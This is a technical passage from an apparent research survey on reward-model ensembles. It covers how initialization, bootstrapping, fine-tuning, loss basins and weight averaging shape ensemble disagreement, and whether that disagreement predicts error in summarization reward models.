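The bootstrapped ensemble also ranks the pairs' uncertainty in the wrong order. Its spread is 0.23 for the pair that differs in accuracy, on which we have 100 labels, and 0.10 for the pair that differs in formality, on which we have none. The plain ensemble's spread is too small for both pairs, but it is correctly larger for the formality pair. Adding the bootstrap brings the spread for the accuracy pair closer to the correct value, but an active learning rule based on the spread would now select more accuracy comparisons for raters to label. The order is wrong whenever the initial spread in the direction without data is smaller than the bootstrap spread in the direction with data.

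Assuming a narrower prior, with a standard deviation of 0.1, does not make the ensemble match the posterior. Under that prior, the posterior for θ₁ would peak at 0.20 and the more accurate summary would have a 55 percent chance of winning, but the ensemble gives it 75 percent. The members have moved in the direction with data as if the prior were wide, yet they vary in the direction without data as if it were narrow. A prior that is wide for accuracy and narrow for formality would fit, but we would have no reason to choose it before knowing which comparisons the raters had labelled.

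### Disagreement that comes from the initialization

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of the result in the formality column. It assumes a linear model with more weights than data points and noiseless targets. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error until it fits every point. The ensemble variance for a new input x is then α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that lies outside the space spanned by the training inputs. Under a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the exact variance, and this ratio can be arbitrarily large or small because α is a training setting. In the formality example, α = 0.1 and τ = 1, so the ensemble variance is 100 times too small.

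Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 data points. For α between about 0.03 and 10, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9 percent. The measured variance matched the posterior variance only where α equalled τ. The same mathematics makes sample-then-optimize exact. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior and the data have no noise, each trained model is a posterior sample.

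Reward models violate several of these assumptions, including the squared loss, since they usually use a logistic loss. For a linear head, the main step of the proof still works with the logistic loss. The gradient from each comparison is a multiple of the difference between the two feature vectors, so plain gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to all of these differences. The ensemble keeps its initial spread in those directions, no matter when training stops. Adam-type optimizers rescale each weight separately, so they can move the weights in those directions too. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero in every direction, which shrinks the spread.

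The assumption of noise-free targets matters more. When raters contradict one another, no setting of the weights fits every label, and the loss has a definite minimum in each direction that the comparisons cover. All members of a plain ensemble converge on that minimum, as they did on θ₁ = 1.10. The posterior still has some width in these directions because 100 noisy labels leave uncertainty. Young's formula omits this width, but bootstrapping supplies it in the example.

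If raters never contradict one another, the logistic loss has no minimum. Suppose the more accurate summary had won all 100 times. Under our prior, the posterior for θ₁ would peak at 3.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. An ensemble without a pull would keep raising θ₁ for as long as training continued, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The bootstrap would hardly help, because any reweighting of 100 wins is still unanimous. Members would differ only in how fast their θ₁ rose, and at a given stopping time the standard deviation of θ₁ across members would be about 0.1. Osband and colleagues describe a similar failure in reinforcement learning. If an agent has seen only zero rewards, every bootstrapped member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited.

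Early stopping puts a real ensemble between these cases. In a direction where the loss has curvature a, training for a time t shrinks the initial difference between two members by a factor of about e^(−at), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. When training ends, members therefore keep much of their initial spread in directions that the comparisons cover only weakly. Stopping early thus acts roughly like anchoring each member to its starting point with a prior precision of 1/t. For the result to approximate a posterior, the initialization and the training time would have to imply the same prior, with α² close to t. Developers normally choose the two separately, setting the initialization for stable training and the number of epochs for accuracy on held-out comparisons. The backbone also starts from the same point in every member, so anchoring adds no diversity there.

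Young's formula also assumes that the model is linear in its weights, which is true of a head on a frozen backbone but not of a model whose features change during training. Bobby He and colleagues studied an intermediate case, very wide networks trained in all layers with squared loss. Before training, the network's random function follows a Gaussian process, so its values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Training removes the function's errors at the training points and extends that correction to other inputs through a kernel, a function that determines how strongly a change at one input affects another. The trained network is a posterior sample only if this kernel is proportional to the covariance of the initial random function. The two match when only the last layer is trained, but not when all layers are, because the earlier layers then contribute to the correction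 without adding matching variance to the initial function. He and colleagues restore the match by adding to each ensemble member a fixed random function with the missing variance. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the modified ensemble makes more cautious predictions than a standard one. Their analysis requires random initial weights in every layer, so it does not cover a pre-trained backbone.

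We can at least find out what prior a random head implies before training it. If the entries of the hidden vector have a typical size of 1, the 2,048-input head with default initialization described earlier gives initial rewards with a standard deviation of about 0.58. For two responses whose hidden vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the initial reward difference has a standard deviation of about 0.26. A difference of one standard deviation in either direction gives a preference probability of roughly 0.44 or 0.56. As a prior, this is near certainty that raters are almost indifferent between the two responses. A developer could measure this spread on real pairs by scoring them with untrained members, then scale the head until the spread looks reasonable.

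### Members that agree on a hedge

Disagreement can also vanish because training reliably finds the best prediction. In Young's construction, two equally likely states of the world have the same training data, but a new label depends on the state. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the label is 1 with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.9 in the other. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.5. If every member outputs 0.5, the ensemble shows no disagreement, whereas samples from the posterior would be split between 0.1 and 0.9. Young measures the true epistemic uncertainty by the information that the label carries about the state, which is 0.368 nats here. In ensembles of eight small networks, the corresponding measure of disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed the same.

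The proof assumes that the best prediction is unique and that training converges to it from any random seed. It covers networks trained across many tasks, each with its own dataset and hidden state. Such a network learns to hedge because it has trained on many examples of both states. A reward model trains on one dataset from one population of raters, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Young presents the theorem as one of two extremes, with practical ensembles in between.

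Reward models can nevertheless end up with the same hedge for a different reason. In the earlier comparisons, the longer summary was always the more accurate one. A linear head that starts near zero therefore receives identical gradients for length and accuracy, learns both equally, and ends close to r = A + L. If each weight is initialized with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reward difference between a long, inaccurate summary and a short, accurate one has a standard deviation of 0.14 across members, so nearly all of them predict a preference probability close to 0.50. Under a prior with standard deviation 1 for each weight, the posterior standard deviation of that difference would be 1.41, and sampled probabilities would commonly range from 0.20 to 0.80. The ensemble's average prediction is right, but its members disagree so little that raters would appear to be known to be evenly split.

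### Usefulness without a posterior

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues claim that deep ensembles are exact posteriors if the prior is allowed to depend on the data. Suppose every member reaches the maximum likelihood, and the prior puts probability 1/n on each of the n members. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these probabilities by the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. They prove that priors of this kind maximize the probability of the data. Empirical Bayes methods, which learn the prior from the data, usually choose it this way.

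The proof is sound, but it doesn't help us interpret the ensemble's spread. Five identical copies of one reward model would meet its conditions as well as five very different ones, as long as all fit the data equally well. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion does not determine which of these priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong. The premise also fits reward models poorly. Bootstrapped members maximize different likelihoods, early stopping leaves members short of the maximum, and when labels are unanimous, the likelihood may have no maximum. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also cite a result by Wild and colleagues (2024) that, with a prior fixed in advance, ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train jointly with a term that rewards diversity.

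Wilson and Izmailov argue that an accurate predictive distribution does not require posterior samples. The example with accuracy and formality supports them if we want only the average prediction. For the new pair, the more accurate and more formal summary has a 64 percent chance of winning under the posterior and a 66 percent chance under the plain ensemble, even though the ensemble has only a tenth of the correct spread. But the ensemble understates the uncertainty in that prediction. The 95 percent range for the probability is 0.28 to 0.90 under the posterior and 0.62 to 0.69 under the ensemble.

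Work that Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues summarize suggests that ensembles improve uncertainty estimates mainly by being more accurate, rather than through the diversity of their members. Abe and colleagues (2022 and 2024) found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble gives uncertainty estimates of the same quality. This supports averaging reward models, but is only weak evidence that their disagreement can be trusted as a measure of uncertainty.

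Ensemble disagreement can still be useful if it is wrong only by a constant factor. Choosing the most uncertain pairs to label requires only that they be ranked correctly, and when the penalty is β times the spread, changing β can correct a uniform tenfold error. The bootstrapped ensemble in the example doesn't meet this condition. Its spread is about right for accuracy but ten times too small for formality, so no single β works for both.

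Experiments outside preference learning show that adding a prior can matter. Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks to classify film reviews by sentiment, then tested them on unrelated inputs. On one set of random inputs, ensembles with neither anchoring nor a pull towards zero made predictions with at least 90 percent confidence in 7.5 percent of cases. Anchoring reduced this to 0.9 percent, while a pull towards zero reduced it only to 5.5 percent. However, anchoring also lowered accuracy on the reviews from 89.1 to 87.7 percent. On Reuters texts, the two methods had about the same effect, reducing the share of confident predictions from 10.2 percent to 4.9 percent with anchoring and 5.1 percent with a pull towards zero.

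Osband and colleagues tested agents on a task in which only one long sequence of moves earns a positive total reward. For an agent that explores at random, the number of attempts needed doubles with each extra move. They gave each of 20 bootstrapped ensemble members a fixed random function, called a randomized prior, and trained a second network so that the sum of the two fitted the data. The number of attempts then grew roughly with the cube of the sequence length. Neither bootstrapping alone nor pulling the weights towards their random starting values scaled to long sequences. Pulling the weights and adding a random function give identical posterior samples in a linear model, but only the added function worked well in these networks. Osband and colleagues suspect that penalizing a very large number of weights does little to control the function the network computes. A reward model has far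 more weights than their networks, so a method that is exact for a linear head may lose most of its effect when the whole backbone is trained.

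## What full-network fine-tuning does to the differences between members

Gleave and Irving expected full-network fine-tuning to make members with different random heads diverge at every layer. A model with two linear layers is small enough to show when this happens and whether it also makes the members' rewards differ.

### A random head on a linear backbone

In a simplified linear model, each text is a vector x and its reward is r(x) = w · Bx. The matrix B is the backbone, which starts at the same B₀ in every member. The vector w is the head, which starts at a different random w₀ in each. Real backbones have many layers and are not linear.

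A comparison enters the loss only through the difference δ = x⁺ − x⁻ between its two texts, because the reward difference is w · Bδ. Let g = 1 − σ(w · Bδ), the probability that the member gives to the response the rater rejected. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the layers by

ΔB = ηg wδᵀ and Δw = ηg Bδ.

The outer product wδᵀ is the matrix with wᵢδⱼ in row i and column j. Adding it to B moves the features of δ in the direction of w. These directions are nearly perpendicular for two random heads.

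With a single comparison, a δ of length 1 and small steps, we can solve these equations exactly. Write u₀ = B₀δ for the starting features and G for the sum of ηg over all steps. Then

w = cosh(G) w₀ + sinh(G) u₀ and Bδ = sinh(G) w₀ + cosh(G) u₀.

Suppose w₀ and u₀ are perpendicular and have length 1, and training stops when the reward difference reaches 1.10, which corresponds to a 75 percent preference. Training then stops at G = 0.47, when the features of δ have moved by 0.49w₀ + 0.11u₀. For two members with perpendicular heads, the cosine between these movements is only 0.05, so their backbones have diverged.

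Their rewards have not. For any difference z between two texts, the trained reward difference is

r(z) = w · B₀z + 0.61 (δ · z).

The second term is the whole effect of changing the backbone, and it is the same in both members. Fine-tuning shifts the features along a direction set by each member's head, and the head then measures them along that same direction, so the resulting change in reward does not depend on which direction it is.

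The cancellation holds for any number of comparisons. Let q = Bᵀw, so that r(z) = q · z, and let a be the sum of ηgδ over the comparisons in one small step. The step changes q by |w|²a + BᵀBa, BᵀB by aqᵀ + qaᵀ, and |w|² by 2q · a. Predicting the later values of these three quantities requires no other information about w or B. If two members start with the same rewards and equally long heads, and train on the same data in the same order, they compute the same reward function throughout training, however far apart their backbones move. A random head creates disagreement only through the starting rewards w₀ · B₀z and the head's length, and both would vary just as much on a frozen backbone.

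Now take a z that is orthogonal to every δ in the training data. Each update to B ends in δᵀ, so it leaves Bz unchanged. Every member keeps the shared features B₀z, and its reward difference is w · B₀z. The table gives the result after training on the single comparison above, for random heads of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions:

| Features that the shared backbone gives to z | Average reward difference | Standard deviation across members |
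|---|---|---|
| Length 1, perpendicular to the features of δ | 0 | 0.025 |
| Identical to the features of δ | 0.49 | 0.012 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

The middle row describes a mistake that the members would share. Suppose the compared texts differ in accuracy but never in how confident they sound, and the pre-trained backbone represents confidence and accuracy by the same features. Every member then rewards confidence almost half as strongly as accuracy, although no rater expressed a preference for it. The members also disagree less about confidence than about an unrelated feature. In the last row, the backbone represents the two texts identically, so no choice of head can make a member prefer one, and the members cannot disagree about which is better.

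Some of these limits don't apply to real networks. In a nonlinear backbone, moving the features in different directions changes which units respond to later inputs, so members that start with the same rewards can come to assign different ones. Adam-type optimizers can change B in directions that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged. Different data orders and bootstrap weights also give members different values of a. Experiments are needed to determine how much these effects matter.

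### Fine-tuned copies in one loss basin

A common test of whether two trained networks have ended up in the same region is to move in a straight line between their weights. For weights θ_A and θ_B, the networks on the line have weights θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α between 0 and 1. The height of the barrier between them is the largest value along the line of

L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B),

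where L is the loss. If there is no appreciable barrier, the networks are linearly connected and belong to the same loss basin.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang applied this test to image classifiers. They took one checkpoint pre-trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned copies of it to classify chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when those started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies also made more similar mistakes.

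The distances between the copies' networks show how far the copies diverged. If two copies each move a distance d from the pre-trained weights and end a distance D apart, the cosine between their movements is 1 − D²/(2d²). On photographs, d was about 165 and D about 193, which gives a cosine of 0.31. On chest X-rays, the cosine was 0.64. Fine-tuning moved the copies partly in a common direction, unlike in the two-layer model, where the movements were nearly perpendicular.

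The fine-tuned copies had the most similar features in their early layers. On chest X-rays, a standard index of feature similarity between two fine-tuned copies was 0.82 in the first block of layers and 0.16 in the last. For networks trained from scratch, it was 0.01 and 0.04. If reward models behave the same way, ensemble members mostly share low-level features and differ in how their upper layers combine them.

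The training of these copies may have done too little to separate them. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) tried to push such copies apart. Their basic recipe closely resembles the one for a fine-tune ensemble, although the tasks were again image classification. The five copies in each ensemble stayed in one basin, and these ensembles were 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate than ensembles from separate pre-training runs.

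Sadrtdinov and colleagues then used snapshot ensembling, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate of a single network and saves a copy at the end of each cycle. High learning rates drove the network out of the basin, but each successive copy was less accurate on test images, even though its training accuracy stayed level or rose, and the ensemble got worse. The network was overfitting the new task and losing what it had gained from pre-training. Developers who use this method to make reward models differ more could increase disagreement just by making some members worse.

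A gentler variant, StarSSE, worked better. It fine-tunes one network normally and starts all the others from that network, usually with a higher learning rate. On a scene-recognition dataset, this raised the accuracy of a five-member ensemble from 62.2 to 64.2 percent without any member leaving the basin. But StarSSE ensembles were less robust than ordinary fine-tuned ensembles on artificially corrupted images.

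Reseeding also has a modest effect on the accuracy of language models. In *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model widely used to classify text. Averaging five members that differed only in random seed raised the score from 83.5 to 84.3 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and by 0.7 points on a sentence-similarity task. Training each member on a random 90 percent of the data increased the gain on MRPC from 0.9 to 1.3 points, but it made the individual members worse, so the final ensemble was slightly less accurate than with reseeding alone.

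Kobayashi and colleagues got larger ensemble gains from the same checkpoint by fine-tuning a different subnetwork for each member, with 30 percent of the weights removed. The best version gained 1.5 points on MRPC and reached 85.1. The subnetworks did not need to differ much, since the simplest version gained 1.1 points even though its sets of remaining weights overlapped by 99 percent. On four other tasks, the pruned members were too inaccurate for the method to help reliably. All of these gains were measured on examples like the training data, so they don't show how much reseeded members disagree on unusual text.

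### Reward models whose weights can be averaged

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, tested linear connectivity on reward models themselves. Their method, weight averaged reward models, turns several fine-tuned members into one network:

1. Start each member from a language model that has already learned to write summaries, and fit a reward head while its backbone is frozen.
2. Fine-tune the whole network several times, with different data orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout rates. Optionally, start the runs from different checkpoints of the summarization model's own fine-tuning.
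3. Average the members' weights, φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M, and use the resulting network as the reward model.

Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces a useless network. One network may detect accuracy in a unit that another uses to detect length, so the averaged unit does neither job well. Ramé and colleagues found that they could average the weights of their reward models without this problem. They tested the models on 92,000 comparisons between summaries, which came from different models than the training summaries did. At every point on the line between two members' weights, accuracy was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two members' accuracies. Averaging the weights also gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging the rewards. We would expect this for members whose weights are close together, because the reward is then almost a linear function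 of the weights between them.

This result depends on the starting head. In the two-layer model, averaging the weights of M members with perpendicular random heads gives a reward difference of 0.55 + 0.55/M on the training comparison. That is 0.82 for two members and 0.64 for six, although each member alone gives 1.10. The difference shrinks because the parts of the heads and features that lie along random directions cancel one another. Ramé and colleagues avoid random heads for a related reason, to keep the members connected and to prevent training from distorting the pre-trained features. But their members then no longer differ in their starting heads, so they may be more alike than those of Gleave and Irving.

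Sadrtdinov and colleagues used random output layers. Their ordinary fine-tuned copies were in the same loss basin, but averaging the copies' weights brought no improvement over a single copy.

WARM performs well as a reward model. Ramé and colleagues trained small PaLM language models as reward models, using preference labels from a larger PaLM model instead of people. A policy trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4 percent of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. Averaging ten delayed over-optimization further but did not improve the best policy. The model that supplied the training labels also judged the comparisons, so the win rate measures agreement with that model. To save compute, the comparison with ordinary ensembles in reinforcement learning used only two members. Averaging their weights beat averaging their rewards, as scored by a separate,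 larger reward model.

Ramé and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which each run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. A large ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to pⱼ, while the weight average gives it one proportional to pⱼ², because the feature has to be present in both the averaged backbone and the averaged head. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, but one that a fifth of the runs learn gets 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the weight average. Weight averaging should therefore suppress accidental patterns that only a few members learn. In support of this, when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the averaged network reproduced fewer of the false labels than the ensemble and was more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries.

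WARM suppresses the patterns on which members disagree. Its single reward does not show that disagreement, so it cannot replace an ensemble for estimating uncertainty. It also cannot correct an error that all members share. As Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, if every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, their average will probably do so too.

Requiring members to be linearly connected limits their diversity. Weight averaging works only if the members' internal features are compatible, so the requirement excludes members that solve the task with quite different features, which are the members most likely to judge an unusual text differently. Ramé and colleagues describe a trade-off between keeping the weights connected and making them diverse. Members in one basin can still disagree widely. In the earlier head-only example, the loss was convex, so all the anchored members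 lay in a single basin, yet their spread nearly matched the posterior's.

### Copies that match on the test set and disagree elsewhere

The strongest evidence that reseeded copies can disagree comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the training examples, which are two of the sources of variation in a fine-tune ensemble.

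On held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. If their errors were independent, two models with 84 percent accuracy choosing among three labels would agree on at most about 73 percent, so the models largely shared their errors.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of examples designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This usually works on the training data but fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On such examples, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across the 100 models. The training data did not determine whether a model should rely on word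 order, and how far each model did so depended on the random seed.

An ensemble should reveal this sort of uncertainty, which resembles both the earlier case of length and accuracy and the underspecification that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models. Data order and random starting weights in the output layer can therefore together be enough to make members differ greatly far from the data, even with a shared backbone.

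The models do not always disagree. They were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and all 100 were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary held-out examples. McCoy and colleagues note that some of those 526 have doubtful labels, but on the others an ensemble of any size drawn from these models would have been unanimous and wrong.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked this variation to loss basins. They used McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, so their results on this task are not independent evidence that seeds matter. They compared the five best and five worst models on the examples that defeat the shared-words shortcut. Loss stayed low along straight lines in weight space between models in the same group, but lines between models from different groups tended to cross a barrier of higher loss, even though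 loss was measured on ordinary examples.

Juneja and colleagues measured the highest loss barrier on any part of the line between each pair of models, and grouping the models by this measure produced two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster relied on which words appeared, while those in the larger one were more sensitive to sentence structure. Cluster membership predicted performance on the unusual examples much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. They also found distinct clusters in their own models trained to detect duplicate questions, and in a grammar task, although outlying models were extremely rare in the grammar task.

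More training did not bring the clusters together. Some models near the boundary moved to the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly into it. Fine-tuning from one pre-trained checkpoint can therefore end in a few different basins, and a small ensemble can easily miss the less common ones. If one run in ten ends in the minority basin, 59 percent of five-member ensembles contain no model from it, and nothing in those ensembles shows that the data can be fitted another way.

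Different tasks may explain much of the conflict with Neyshabur and colleagues, who studied images. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) examined both images and language with a more controlled method. It copied a network, slightly changed the copy's weights and trained both with the same data order and other random choices, so any later divergence came from the initial change. In an image network with random initial weights, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier between the two networks by the end of training.

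Pre-trained networks tolerated much larger changes, which supports the view that fine-tuned copies tend to stay together. But more pre-training did not always make them more stable. For BERT models on two language-inference tasks, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning began from the last of three checkpoints, after 2 million steps of pre-training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, a more modern text-generating model, on mathematics problems, longer pre-training also sometimes made it less stable. We therefore cannot assume that reward models fine-tuned from a heavily pre-trained backbone will all end up in one basin, or that they will end up in several.

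In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between two sets of weights had little or no correlation with the barrier between them. Networks with no barrier between them could still have different internal features. Kwok and colleagues found that greater differences in features improved an ensemble's accuracy for networks trained from scratch on small images, but not for fine-tuned vision transformers.

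Unstable training can also make members differ in ways that have little to do with uncertainty about the task. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on MRPC. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, the estimates of the true variation in quality were 0.21 and 2.08 points. The smaller model's runs were thus almost equally good overall and differed mostly in which examples they got wrong. The larger model's runs differed in quality, so some of the disagreement in an ensemble of them would come from runs that trained badly.

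### Diversity that ordinary training misses

A single basin may contain more variety than fine-tuning produces. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *How Good is a Single Basin?* with image classifiers trained from scratch. They trained one network for part of the usual time, copied it and finished training the copies with different data orders. The shared start kept the copies in one basin. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the copies averaged 73.5 percent accuracy and an ensemble of five reached 75.9 percent. An ensemble of five fully independent networks reached 78.2 percent.

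Lion and colleagues then trained each copy, still starting from the shared point, to imitate the predictions of an independent network from another basin. This method, called distillation, raised the ensemble's accuracy to 77.6 percent with almost no loss of connectivity. Distillation can improve a network by itself, so they also applied it to the independent networks. The ensemble of those networks improved only to 78.4 percent, which suggests that most of the copies' gain came from knowledge of the other basins. For vision transformers, distillation closed a smaller part of the gap.

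The basin therefore contained networks that disagreed usefully, but ordinary training did not find them without outside guidance. To use the same method for reward models, a developer would first have to train members in other basins, which would already provide the diversity. The experiments also excluded pre-trained networks and mainly measured accuracy on familiar images. They do show that sharing a basin does not by itself make members' predictions similar.

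### Different weights and different predictions

An ensemble's members can be diverse in their weights, in their predictions near the training data, or in their predictions far from it. Two members of the two-layer model can have very different weights but identical rewards for every text. McCoy and colleagues' models gave mostly the same labels on ordinary examples but behaved very differently when the subject and object were swapped. We therefore can't infer how far members' scores will differ on a new kind of text from the distance between their weights or from their agreement on held-out comparisons.

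An ensemble's value as an approximate posterior depends on its members' predictions, which should differ mainly where the comparisons do not settle the preference. Tuning an ensemble for the largest gain on held-out comparisons may therefore select for the wrong property, as StarSSE's weaker results on corrupted images illustrate.

A test for reward models could follow the design of HANS. If longer summaries were usually more accurate in the training comparisons, the developer could write new pairs in which the shorter summary is more accurate. The developer could then compare the spread of the members' reward differences on these pairs with the spread on ordinary pairs. A similar spread on both would suggest that the members had all learned to weigh length against accuracy in the same way. A much larger spread on the new pairs would mean that fine-tuning had preserved some of the relevant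 uncertainty, provided that each member still performed well on ordinary comparisons.

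## Does disagreement predict error? The test on summarization reward models

Gleave and Irving tested directly whether ensemble members disagree more on the comparisons they get wrong. They used versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and about 1.3 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned these models on 92,858 of the comparisons between Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and kept another 50,719 for testing. To see how the models handled unfamiliar text, they also used 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles.

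After training on the full dataset, the models agreed with the human label on 60.7, 61.8 and 64.8 percent of the Reddit test comparisons, in order of size. Noisy labels limit how high these figures can go, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues scored between 57.4 and 67.5 percent on different parts of the data. Poor training is therefore unlikely to explain the ensemble results that follow.

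### Four ways to choose the next label

In the active-learning experiment, the 417-million-parameter model received 4,096 labels. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one of them. Gleave and Irving compared four rules for choosing:

| Rule | Comparison it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any of the 16 |
| Uncertainty | The one with a predicted probability closest to 0.5 |
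| Thompson | The one to which a randomly picked member gives the highest reward |
| Variance | The one on which the members' probabilities vary most |

Suppose three ensemble members give probabilities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 for pair A, and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.75 for pair B. The uncertainty rule selects A because its average is 0.50, while B's is 0.55. The variance rule selects B because its probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.01 for A. Gleave and Irving expected the uncertainty rule to waste labels on pairs that split the raters, since label noise varies a lot between pairs of summaries and can mask epistemic uncertainty.

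Thompson sampling comes from problems where the goal is to find the option with the highest payoff. Here the goal is to learn an accurate reward function, and a comparison can include a high-reward summary without being informative. Thompson sampling also compares rewards across prompts, so the arbitrary constant C(x) can affect its choice. The variance rule avoids both problems, and Gleave and Irving count it as having improved learning on about three quarters of Christiano and colleagues' tasks.

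None of the rules significantly beat random selection on either Reddit posts or news articles. But the experiment used only five random seeds, which is too few to rule out a modest gain. With the full dataset, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 417-million-parameter model's accuracy was plus or minus 3 points. If the active-learning runs varied as much, a difference between two rules would have to be about 3.5 points to be significant, which is a lot for a model that beat guessing by only 11.8 points after training on all the labels. The algorithm could also choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving note that pairs written for the purpose might have been more informative.

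Later work on active learning has had mixed results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022), which Irving co-wrote, reported that ensembles did reduce the number of labels needed to fine-tune BERT. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a different selection rule on language models of up to 7 billion parameters and found little or no benefit.

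### An oracle with known probabilities

Active learning can fail even if the spread is a good measure of uncertainty. The selection rule may use the spread badly, or all the comparisons may be about equally informative, in which case no rule can do much better than selecting at random. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the spread on its own.

They replaced the human raters with an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. They drew labels at random from its predicted probabilities, so if the oracle gave a summary a 70 percent chance of winning, the label had a 70 percent chance of favouring it. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with these labels. Because they knew the exact probability behind each label, which they couldn't know with human raters, they could measure how far the ensemble's predictions were from those probabilities.

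They measured the error on each comparison by the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. When the ensemble's probability p is close to the oracle's probability q, this is roughly (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). The denominator hardly changes for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, so the measure is nearly proportional to the squared error there. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this error and the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities. This correlation is 1 if ranking the comparisons by variance and by error gives the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

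The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, and it also rose modestly with model size. Suppose we pick two comparisons at random and guess that the one with the larger spread has the larger error. If the two rankings are related as they would be for jointly normal variables, we would be right about 58 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and 62 percent at 0.36. Bootstrapping usually gave slightly higher correlations, but the difference was not significant.

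Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty estimates are better than random but poor, explaining at most 13 percent of the variance in error. The 13 percent is the square of a rank correlation of 0.36, so strictly it refers to the ranks of the errors, not their sizes.

### Why the average can be calibrated when the spread is uninformative

The ensembles' average probabilities were well calibrated. When Gleave and Irving grouped predictions into ten bins by confidence, the share in each bin that matched the human labels was close to the bin's average confidence. Calibration improved with more data and larger models.

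This is compatible with a weak correlation between spread and error, because calibration only concerns averages over many comparisons. Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts 0.70 for all of the following comparisons:

| Share of comparisons | Ensemble's probability | Oracle's probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One quarter | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One quarter | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

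The first summary wins 70 percent of the time overall, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong by 0.20 on half of the comparisons, and its members never disagree. Their disagreement would predict the errors only if they agreed on the comparisons in the top row and disagreed on the others. Calibration of the average prediction does not test this, since many different sets of members have the same average.

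### How high the correlation could be

Even exact posterior samples would not give a correlation of 1, because uncertainty measures only how large an error is likely to be. A very uncertain prediction can still be right by luck.

Researchers who predict molecular properties have run into the same problem. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation that drew errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations. The rank correlation between the true standard deviations and the sizes of the errors was only 0.55. When the largest standard deviation was three times the smallest, the correlation fell to 0.31. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) likewise argues against using a perfect predictor of errors as the standard for judging uncertainties.

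Gleave and Irving do not calculate the corresponding maximum for their test, but we can estimate it. Suppose the ensemble reports the exact posterior variance V for each comparison, and the true value is a draw from a normal posterior with that variance. The squared error is then V times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which is the square of a standard normal variable. Taking logarithms gives

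log(squared error) = log V + log χ²₁.

The second term is pure luck, and its variance is π²/2, or 4.93. If log V has standard deviation s across comparisons, the correlation between log V and the log of the squared error is

s / √(s² + 4.93).

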